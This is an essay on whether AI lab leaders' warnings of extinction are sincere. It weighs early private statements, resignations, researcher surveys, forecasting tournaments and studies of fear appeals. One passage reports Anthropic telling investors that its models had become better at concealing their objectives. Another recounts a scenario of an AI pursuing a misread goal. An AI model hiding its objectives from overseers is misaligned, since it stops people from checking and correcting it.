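What the heads of the labs said in private, or before they had companies to promote, is better evidence of their beliefs than the words of lobbyists and campaign advertisers, who have something to win. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) relies heavily on such evidence. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten and worries about extinction himself, claims that the lab leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had AI companies. He adds that researchers with no ties to the labs are just as worried, which surveys can test, and that a plot to sell AI by frightening people would be "incredibly dumb".

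If he is right about the dates, the leaders can't have invented the danger to sell products they had not yet thought of. But an early warning supports a later one only if their claims are roughly the same.

### Amodei's argument with Yudkowsky

Alexander's main evidence is a conversation held on 27 October 2013, two years before OpenAI existed. Dario Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. He, the graduate student Jacob Steinhardt, and Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell met Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, to argue about MIRI's strategy. MIRI recorded the meeting and published an edited 62-page transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*. The document is therefore public, but Amodei had no AI company to promote at the time.

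MIRI (2014), a summary that all the participants approved, records that Karnofsky opened the conversation by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often talked about how bad MIRI's strategy was. Yudkowsky then described an AI that makes people happy by making them smile and, once it is powerful enough, covers the world with smiley faces. Amodei called this "a very strangely written AI", because a machine that knew how to make people smile would already need a detailed understanding of what makes them happy. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would understand the difference between smiles and happiness perfectly well, but its programmers had misunderstood what it was aiming at. Amodei and Steinhardt found this whole class of failures "implausible".

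Amodei also suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world would first make crippling mistakes about how the world works, so safety and competence might go together. Yudkowsky answered that although a safe AI has to work, an AI can work without being safe.

Amodei accepted that an AI devoted to making paperclips was logically possible, and that an error while an AI was rewriting itself could change its purpose. The kind of AI that seemed dangerous to him was one that considered people's reactions when it planned what to tell them. But he gave no probability of catastrophe, and he said that Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for an AI with safe goals, "might deserve to be taken seriously or it might not".

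That is far from the 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe he gives today, so Alexander is wrong to call the warnings the same. But the transcript shows that Amodei thought the subject worth a long argument when he had nothing to sell. It doesn't rule out self-serving belief, because his estimate seems to have risen over the years he worked for AI companies and then founded one.

He had another reason to become more worried, though. In 2013 he said the "linchpin" of his disagreement with Yudkowsky was how easily people would be able to see what an AI was doing internally. He and Steinhardt expected this to be fairly easy for a system that only answered questions. Thirteen years later Anthropic warned investors that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, so on this point events had supported Yudkowsky's view more than his own.

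The record from 2017 better supports Alexander. Amodei was then a researcher at OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit and gave its staff no shares. That July, *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017) described him as concerned about AI risk and summarized his view that the most valuable safety research would also help with present problems. The same month, Amodei told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he worked mainly on safety, that his team so far consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, and that he hoped rival organizations could be made to cooperate.

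Amodei was saying similar things inside OpenAI. Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* report that Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, as an adviser in 2017. Hedley gave executives a presentation on how a coalition of labs might avert a "catastrophic" arms race. By Hedley's account, Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. A proposal to help competitors, made in a closed meeting to an unreceptive colleague, is hard to explain as marketing. Hedley later campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, so he may be biased against Brockman, but that gives him no obvious reason to flatter Amodei.

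### What Altman told Musk

Altman is a harder case because his best-known private warnings went to Elon Musk, a rich man whose help he wanted. In February 2015, when he ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In a second post he said governments should regulate it. In May he emailed Musk to propose that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI". In a June email he suggested that five people, including himself, Musk and Dustin Moskovitz, should govern the technology. Both emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

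| Date | What Altman said | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's existence | Blog readers |
| May 2015 | People almost certainly can't stop AI, so someone other than Google should build it first | Musk |
| June 2015 | AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world", but there will be great companies in the meantime | The public |
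| June 2015 | Safety should be "a first-class requirement" | Musk |
| May 2023 | Signed the statement on extinction | The public |
| November 2023 | "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" | An interviewer |
| September 2024 | An essay on AI's future that named changes in the job market as the only specific harm | Blog readers |
| September 2026 | Agreed that the labs should slow down | The public |

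Altman's private and public statements in 2015 matched, which supports the case that he was sincere. He also sought out people who took the danger seriously but could not offer him large sums of money. His second blog post thanked several of them, especially Amodei, for reading drafts.

The cynical reading is that Altman was telling Musk what he wanted to hear. In August 2014 Musk had written that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in January 2015 he gave $10 million for research on AI safety. By the time Altman published his blog post, anyone hoping for Musk's money knew his views. Even a private email to a prospective donor is partly a pitch, so the emails to Musk are weaker evidence than letters to someone with nothing to give would be.

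Musk adopted the cynical reading in his lawsuit, which accused Altman of exploiting Musk's fear of AI. The case went to trial in the spring of 2026. Musk testified that Altman and others had not been honest with him about their plans for the nonprofit, according to The Citizen's *Elon Musk testifies Sam Altman was not 'honest' about OpenAI's nonprofit mission* (2026). His lawyers claimed that OpenAI's leaders had duped him into donating $38 million, as Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports. OpenAI's lawyer responded by questioning Musk about his emails from before OpenAI's founding. In them, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*, he had discussed whether an ordinary for-profit company would be better.

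Altman testified that the founders did not want any single person to control artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that Musk wanted control of the planned for-profit company and that the other founders refused. If Altman had raised the danger only to please Musk, he would have had less reason to refuse and risk losing Musk's money. But the refusal also left Altman in charge, so it is consistent with ambition as well as principle.

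In May the jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* says the evidence included text messages, emails and Brockman's private journal. In one 2017 entry, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. The entry is good evidence of a financial motive, but it doesn't show whether he or Altman exaggerated the danger. Musk's lawyers had years to look for a message in which Altman admitted exaggerating, which would have helped their case a great deal. None seems to have come out, and that counts modestly in Altman's favor.

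Altman's later statements don't fit the theory that he was only trying to win over Musk. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, yet Altman signed the extinction statement five years later. He then became more cheerful as OpenAI's business grew, the opposite of what we would expect if fear helped sales. He may have changed his mind or found that customers and legislators preferred optimism. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) took the testimony as a sign that the heads of AI companies struggle to present themselves as more principled than their rivals. The most likely explanation of the 2015 emails is that Altman was worried and also knew that his worry would appeal to Musk.

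### What three people gave up

A resignation can be a costly signal, but how costly depends on what the person loses by leaving. Losing vested stock is a pure loss because the employee has already earned it, whereas unvested stock is partly payment for work they will no longer have to do.

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused could lose their equity. Kokotajlo refused to sign, which put his vested stock at risk. Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million. Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* that June that the amount was about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

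In May, after Vox published the terms, OpenAI told former employees that it had not canceled anyone's vested equity and would not. If OpenAI kept that promise, Kokotajlo did not lose his stock, so it is misleading to say simply that he gave it up. His refusal is still strong evidence that he was sincere, because he refused before OpenAI backed down, when he expected to lose the money.

Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 is weaker evidence of this kind. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers without considering how it would affect Google. But he was 75, said he was getting too old for detailed technical work, and had been wealthy since Google bought his company for $44 million in 2013. There seems to be no public figure for what leaving cost him. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) points out that the stock of researchers who left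 Google over safety had presumably already vested. Hinton's warning carries weight mainly because he is an expert and was casting doubt on the value of his own life's work.

Jacob Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his stock would have vested. Alexander says Coxon was "likely giving up millions of dollars", but Axios gives no sum. As a made-up example, suppose Anthropic had granted him $4 million in stock over four years. Waiting two more months would have brought him $500,000, and he would have had to stay longer to get the other $3.5 million. Someone who cared only about money and publicity would probably have waited, so leaving early is some evidence that he meant what he said.

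Coxon argued that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. That is true, but he still owns stock in OpenAI. He could profit from that stake if frightening people raises the value of every frontier lab, though it will probably lose value if the slowdown he wants happens.

### Fame as compensation

Attention or a new job can make up for lost stock. Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project. Coxon went from obscurity to fame "literally overnight", according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, though nobody seems to have reported a book deal or new job for him.

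Most people who resign over AI don't become famous. Soon after Coxon left Anthropic, Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, as *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* reports. If one resignation in 50 brings fame worth $5 million, an insincere employee would gain only $100,000 on average by resigning, much less than Kokotajlo stood to lose. The expected gain is higher for someone who can arrange publicity in advance.

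How Coxon's announcement spread therefore matters. He posted it on 8 September 2026. The next day Bret Baier of Fox News asked him whether he had worked with any third parties, and Coxon answered, "Not at all." Later that month Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had been working with him. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* describes the evidence as two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September. The firm has advised MIRI and represented Yudkowsky, but it has also represented Timnit Gebru, who has criticized the focus on extinction.

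The email shows that the firm was seeking interviews for Coxon a day after his post, but it doesn't show that the firm helped him plan the post. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), a hostile account, adds that the firm had booked interviews for Nate Soares in advance to coincide with Coxon's announcement. If so, someone at the firm knew about the announcement beforehand. Coxon told the *Washington Post* that he had not worked with any organization to promote the announcement before he posted it, though about ten people in a group chat had helped spread it. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that, by his account, he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety.

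Both accounts can be true if the firm became involved only after the post, or acted without his knowledge. Otherwise his answer to Baier was false. Neither he nor the firm answered Pirate Wires' questions. Hiring a publicist wouldn't show that he was insincere, because someone who believes humanity is in danger also wants people to listen. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) presents a $20,000 scholarship he received from Moskovitz's foundation in 2022 as suspicious. That sum is too small to explain why he gave up Anthropic stock, and the scholarship suggests that he was interested in such dangers years before he resigned.

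A false denial would still matter, because part of Coxon's warning depends on his word. In his post, which Dalmacija Danas published in Croatian in *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, he wrote that executives and leading researchers choose their words in public to sound reasonable but express fear in private. If that is true, they are understating their fears in public, the reverse of the risk-hype accusation. He named nobody, so outsiders can't check the claim.

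Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, openly said that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company selling safety would be unlikely to choose that message.

Staying at a lab doesn't prove that someone is insincere, either. Alexander has argued against urging every worried employee to quit, partly because he wants people who understand the danger to be inside the labs if attempts at a global pause fail. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should normally stop. Two equally frightened employees could therefore reach different decisions about whether to stay.

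### Sincere founders and their companies

Even a founder who has believed in the danger for years may run a company that chooses its messages for gain, because marketing staff, lawyers and investors also influence what it says. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian legislators that the idea that these concerns are a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", because they are decades old. But he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, similarly says he thinks many of the labs' views on safety are "very genuinely held", but that commercial pressure from cheaper open models also matters.

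A company can also choose to sound less alarmed than its founder. Amodei told Congress that AI models, like cars or airplanes, could be lethal if badly designed or misused. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, criticizes the comparison as too mild for someone with so high a p(doom).

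Founders may sincerely fear AI and still be self-serving about how to respond. In a May 2015 email, Altman wrote that he believed nobody could stop AI, then proposed that he help build it before Google did. Amodei's critics see the same problem in his career. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, an essay on the EA Forum, criticizes them for scaling up OpenAI's GPT models before they founded Anthropic. Early letters and resignations can show that a person feared the technology, but not that building it was the right response.

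Private documents, early statements and resignations also cannot show that the fear was justified. Yudkowsky was eager for superintelligence in 2000 and feared it a few years later. He had no AI product to sell at either time and was presumably sincere both times.

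## What surveys of researchers and experiments on audiences show

Letters and resignations show what a few prominent people believed. Finding out whether people's belief in the danger depends on what they gain from it requires surveying many people, including some with little to gain. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016.

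### What published researchers say

AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, says that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. About 10 percent replied. After the organizers removed people they had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained.

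In the main question, AI Impacts asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier. The mean was higher, at 18 percent, because some people gave very high figures. AI Impacts randomly assigned each person this question or one of two close variants. Across all three, 51 percent of respondents answered at least 10 percent, and 26 percent answered at least 25 percent.

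Journalists often shorten the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* says the headlines after the 2023 survey were variations on a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But respondents could also have been thinking of a future in which people survive and permanently lose control of their lives. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and mentions some evidence that the share is low.

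The answers also depend inconsistently on wording. In 2023 the median estimate was 5 percent for catastrophe from AI advances in general but 10 percent for catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI. The second is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves, but the discrepancy suggests that a researcher's "5 percent" is a rough impression. The surveys are better evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously than that its probability is 5 or 10 percent.

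*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 68 percent of the researchers surveyed in 2023 thought good outcomes from machines better than people at every task were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The survey also found that 55 percent of respondents thought other people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

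### Who answers, and who pays for the survey

If 90 percent of the people invited don't reply, worried researchers may be overrepresented among those who do. If only 25 percent of the non-respondents in 2024 would have given a probability of at least 10 percent, about half the rate among those who answered, the share among everyone invited would be about 28 percent instead of 51. That would still be a large minority, but well short of half the field.

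AI Impacts has some evidence against a bias this large. Its 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention danger. About 95 percent of the people who answered any question finished the survey, so few quit over the questions about extinction. Respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median estimate, 5 percent, as the whole group, and people promoting a cause would be unlikely to describe themselves that way. But some researchers do decline because of their opinions. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents in 2024 why they hadn't taken part, twelve answered, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

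Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2023 survey, so its funding invites the same suspicion as the safety groups' funding. AI Impacts replies that it had little reason to please anyone because money for this work has been easy to find, and that it spent about $100,000 paying respondents $50 each to reduce bias. But money may be easy to find because donors like the results. The payments are better evidence against bias, as is the publication of the questions and anonymized data, which lets skeptics look for leading questions or rerun the survey.

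A different question can produce a different impression. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question. The response rate was only 4 percent. The result doesn't contradict AI Impacts', because someone may think extinction has a 10 percent chance and still worry more about something she considers almost certain. In the 2024 survey, 83 percent thought false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

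### Does a job at a lab make people more afraid?

Alexander claims that experts outside the big companies are "just as concerned" as those inside, citing the 2024 survey, most of whose respondents he describes as academics with no company affiliation. The survey does show that many researchers who don't work for frontier labs are worried, so the fear isn't confined to lab employees. But it doesn't show that the two groups are equally worried, because the organizers think it probably underrepresents lab employees. Frontier labs now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list.

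AI Impacts reports that industry and academic researchers in the 2023 survey both had medians of at least 5 percent. Academics therefore did not mostly dismiss the danger, but the comparison is rough. One group could still have been more worried than the other, and "industry" includes people at banks, carmakers and small software firms, who gain nothing from OpenAI's reputation.

Other studies have too few lab employees to do better. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had 272 experts rank AI risks over several rounds, but only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company. If five of those nine gave a particular answer, the share of all such employees who would give it could easily be anywhere from a quarter to nearly 90 percent. Almost all 272 experts had also worked on AI risk for at least two years, so the academics among them weren't typical academics.

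Interviews suggest that frontier company employees and academics think differently, at least about AI that automates AI research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that everyone interviewed at a frontier company had thought seriously about this possibility and described regular internal discussions of it. Academics often hadn't thought seriously about it, and one doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers "even think about this problem". The academics described a culture of skepticism, formed by decades of broken promises about AI and by peer review, which rewards finding fault. Lab employees see newer systems and also have different incentives, and the interviews can't show how much each contributes to the difference in views.

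One lab employee reported being impressed that the company's leaders raised their worries about this "on their own" in internal discussions. That fits Coxon's claim that executives are afraid in private, though it comes from one anonymous employee with a reason to speak well of the company.

In the autumn of 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published video interviews with twelve current and former lab employees. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that figure absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the chance to a coin toss. Asked about marketing, Mary Phuong of DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts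 and says safety teams are overrepresented, so we can't infer from the interviews what ordinary engineers at these companies think.

The views of famous researchers don't settle the question either. Alexander writes that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023. Bengio, a university professor, is a better example of a researcher without such ties. Hinton, Bengio and their fellow Turing Award winner Yann LeCun all know the technology well, but LeCun is the least alarmed. He says he isn't worried, and he now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, which gives him the largest current stake of the three.

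### Forecasters who think extinction unlikely

The Forecasting Research Institute found much lower estimates among superforecasters, people who had predicted world events unusually accurately in earlier contests. In 2022 it held a tournament in which superforecasters and experts estimated the chances of various catastrophes. Few of the superforecasters had careers that depended on AI or on fear of it. The figures below, which Grace and colleagues reproduce, are for AI causing human extinction by 2100.

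| Group | Median estimate | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| General experts on existential risk | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. Few AI experts took part, so the two groups' intervals overlap slightly and the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap fits the accusation of risk hype, since the people with less to gain were less alarmed. But the experts on nuclear and biological risks gave AI a median of 2 percent, more than five times the superforecasters' figure. They had no obvious interest in making AI look important, and might even have preferred the money to go to their own fields.

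Participants earned money for persuading one another, but the groups were still far apart when the tournament ended. The institute tried again with eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were skeptical. After two months of reading and argument, the worried group's median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25 to 20 percent, while the skeptics' had barely moved from 0.1 percent. The worried group's persistence is only weak evidence of good reasoning. Long questioning by well-informed opponents might have embarrassed people who were just repeating a profitable slogan into larger concessions, but people who have built careers or friendships on a belief also give it up slowly.

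Superforecasters' record of accuracy is a reason to prefer their estimates, but their record on AI is poor. In the 2022 tournament they gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters, who had no stake, were further off. This doesn't refute their 0.38 percent estimate for extinction, because someone can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

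Very small probabilities are hard to elicit. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of AI risk nearly a million times lower after they saw examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning. If researchers are equally suggestible, their median estimate of 5 percent may mean almost nothing. AI Impacts answers that a person who really meant one in a million would write 0 or 1 percent, not 5, which is fairly convincing for the median. It adds that the researchers who have thought most about the subject give somewhat higher figures than the rest, but this could also be because frightened people think about the subject more.

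The institute runs a continuing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts did in 71 percent of the forecasts, and the median expert expected much less than the heads of the leading labs. The lab heads, who have the most to gain, therefore predict the most powerful AI, but predicting progress isn't the same as predicting danger. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, drew an objection that it had reported a figure of 23 percent for rapid progress by 2030 as a probability. The institute had actually asked what share of the panel would later say that a rapid scenario matched events best, and it corrected its report.

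In spring 2026 the institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article asks whether AI will kill us all, and calls the institute's surveys the best attempt at an answer that its writers know of. The article's own answer is that AI probably won't, but that the odds are still worryingly high.

### Three reasons for the same gap

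Selection can create a large difference in opinion even when no money is involved. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience that answered a version of AI Impacts' question before the speakers began. The audience's mean probability was 50.5 percent and its median was between 40 and 60, compared with a mean of 16.2 percent and a median of 5 among the researchers in the 2023 survey. Slightly different wording and more than two years of progress in AI may explain part of the gap, but people who choose to spend an evening or a career on extinction are not a random sample.

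The expert survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many people highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to basic ideas about AI safety, and that those least familiar with these ideas were also the least concerned. Perhaps the arguments are good and convince people who learn them. Or perhaps people who already feel uneasy seek out the arguments, while those who think the subject is silly never read them. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show that the arguments are good.

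Financial interest would also produce the same pattern. A lab employee owns shares, knows about unreleased models and chose to work on something she thought would be powerful, so any of the three could explain a high estimate from her. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to survey the same people every year, before and after they changed jobs or sold shares, which they can't do with a new anonymous sample each time.

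Academics and experts on other dangers share some of the fear of AI, so the evidence so far counts against the idea that money created it. The evidence does little to rule out that a financial stake in AI increases people's fear. If a stake moved an employee's estimate of the risk from 10 to 20 percent, these surveys probably wouldn't detect the change.

### Do stories of extinction distract people?

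Calo complained that talk of a hypothetical catastrophe draws attention away from the harms AI causes now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), published in PNAS. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat and others headlines about its present harms or its benefits. They had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favorable result afterwards.

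Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but didn't make them less worried about present harms. Whatever they had read, participants worried much more about present harms than about extinction. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction theory, in which people have a fixed amount of worry, so worrying more about extinction means worrying less about present harms.

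It is weaker evidence against Calo's version, because he was thinking mainly of governments. A reader can add a worry in a few seconds, but a legislature can hold only so many hearings and a newspaper has one front page. If senators spend an afternoon on extinction, they can't spend it on biased hiring software. Reading a few headlines is also very different from living through three years of such coverage. An experiment on legislators' staff, or a study of what committees dropped when they took up extinction, would test Calo's claim more directly.

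By autumn 2026, more than half the adults in each of six Western countries saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to a poll for Politico reported in *Cursa pentru AI începe să sperie. Se cere o pauză* (Dima, 2026). Roughly half favored a pause in development, from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in Britain, while between 30 and 40 percent preferred to continue. Dima adds that the public considers the researchers' warnings genuine. A poll can't show that the warnings caused these opinions, but if they are meant as advertising for AI, much of the audience still favors pausing its development.

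### Frightening people into action

Health campaigns have tried to frighten people for decades, and psychologists have measured the results. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined studies covering 248 samples and more than 27,000 participants. The studies compared the attitudes, intentions or behavior of people who saw a frightening message with those of people who saw a milder one or none.

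On average, frightening messages worked. The effect was 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who saw the frightening message was more favorable to the recommended action than about 61 percent of the people who didn't. The effect was roughly twice as large when the message also told people that they could act and that acting would help, which psychologists call an efficacy message. Frightening messages without one still had some effect, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear backfired.

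This supports the prediction that a safety group should describe a grave danger and a believable remedy, as MIRI did in its 2025 appeal. It doesn't show that Yudkowsky's despairing message in 2022 should have driven donors away. The studies compared messages that offered hope with messages that left it out, whereas Yudkowsky explicitly told his readers that the available work would probably fail.

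For *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave students articles about global warming that ended either with possible solutions or with the prospect of devastation. Students who believed strongly that the world is just became more skeptical of global warming after reading the bleak ending. The sample was small, but the result suggests that some people reject a danger because they can't bear the conclusion.

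A much larger study, *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), tested eleven approaches on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Messages meant to provoke negative emotions increased online sharing of information the most, by about 12 percent. But none of the eleven approaches made people do more of a tedious task that funded tree planting, and several made them do less. A group that judged its warnings by how widely they were shared could easily overestimate how much help they would bring.

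Health messages also differ from AI warnings in what they ask for. Getting vaccinated protects the person who does it, and doctors can tell her roughly how well it works, whereas giving $100 to a campaign for an AI treaty hardly protects the donor at all, and nobody can tell her whether the campaign will succeed. But Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear worked better for things people do once than for things they must keep doing, and donating once is easier than quitting smoking. The health studies are a reasonable guide to the direction of the effect on donations, but a poor guide to its size.

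### What makes people give

The size of a disaster may have little influence on some people's generosity. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave participants $5 and invited them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about one girl gave $2.38 on average, and those who read statistics about millions of people gave $1.14. A larger replication published in 2023 didn't find this difference, so fundraisers shouldn't rely on it. If the effect is real, it would make fundraising harder for charities that warn of extinction, because they describe eight billion potential victims rather than one identifiable person.

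Most people don't seem to regard extinction as a special kind of disaster, either. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) asked people to compare peace, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone. Only about a quarter thought going from 80 to 100 percent was worse than going from peace to 80 percent. The rest might donate just as readily to prevent a much smaller disaster. If so, a group that exaggerated a disaster into extinction would lose credibility with skeptics and gain little from ordinary donors.

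Rich donors may respond differently from small ones. In *The Effect of Effectiveness* (2017), Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood added scientific evidence of a charity's results to some of its fundraising letters. The evidence made no difference to donations on average, but previous large donors gave more and previous small donors gave less. If the few large donors behind most safety groups resemble Karlan and Wood's, a group would do better to show them results than to make the warning more frightening. However, the experiment was about poverty, and its large donors were far less rich than Moskovitz.

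### From fear to sales

The marketing theory also requires that warnings make customers think better of the product and pay more for it. As Alexander puts the cynics' argument, an AI smart enough to kill everyone must be smart enough for your business. But a customer might also think that a company that can't control its own model is a bad supplier. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't show which reaction is stronger, because they measured what people worried about, not what they would buy.

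Experiments on other products show that a warning can help a seller. In *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, Yael Steinhart, Ziv Carmon and Yaacov Trope (2013) showed smokers an advertisement for an unfamiliar brand of cigarettes, with or without a health warning. The warning reduced purchases among smokers who expected delivery the next day but increased them among those who expected to wait three months. The researchers suggest that, over time, people forget the danger and remember that the seller was honest about it.

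An AI company might also benefit from seeming trustworthy, but the marketing theory says that danger makes the product seem powerful. The smokers also already knew what a cigarette does, while a business buying an AI model often doesn't know what the model can do. The business could therefore learn about the model's abilities from a warning, as well as about the company's character.

Researchers could test directly, and fairly cheaply, whether warnings of danger help sell a model. They could show three groups of business customers the same demonstration. One group would also read the maker's warning that the model could be catastrophic, another would read an equally impressive claim about its abilities with no mention of danger, and the third would read neither. Each customer would then rate the model and bid real money for access. If the group that read the warning bid more than the group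 that read the claim about abilities, danger itself would be helping to sell the model. If those two groups bid the same, the warning would be no better than ordinary advertising. A similar test with investors would need them to buy shares, because people can take risks in a questionnaire that they wouldn't take with their own money.

The launches of GPT-2 and Mythos can't replace this experiment, because nobody knows how buyers and investors would have reacted to the same models without the warnings.
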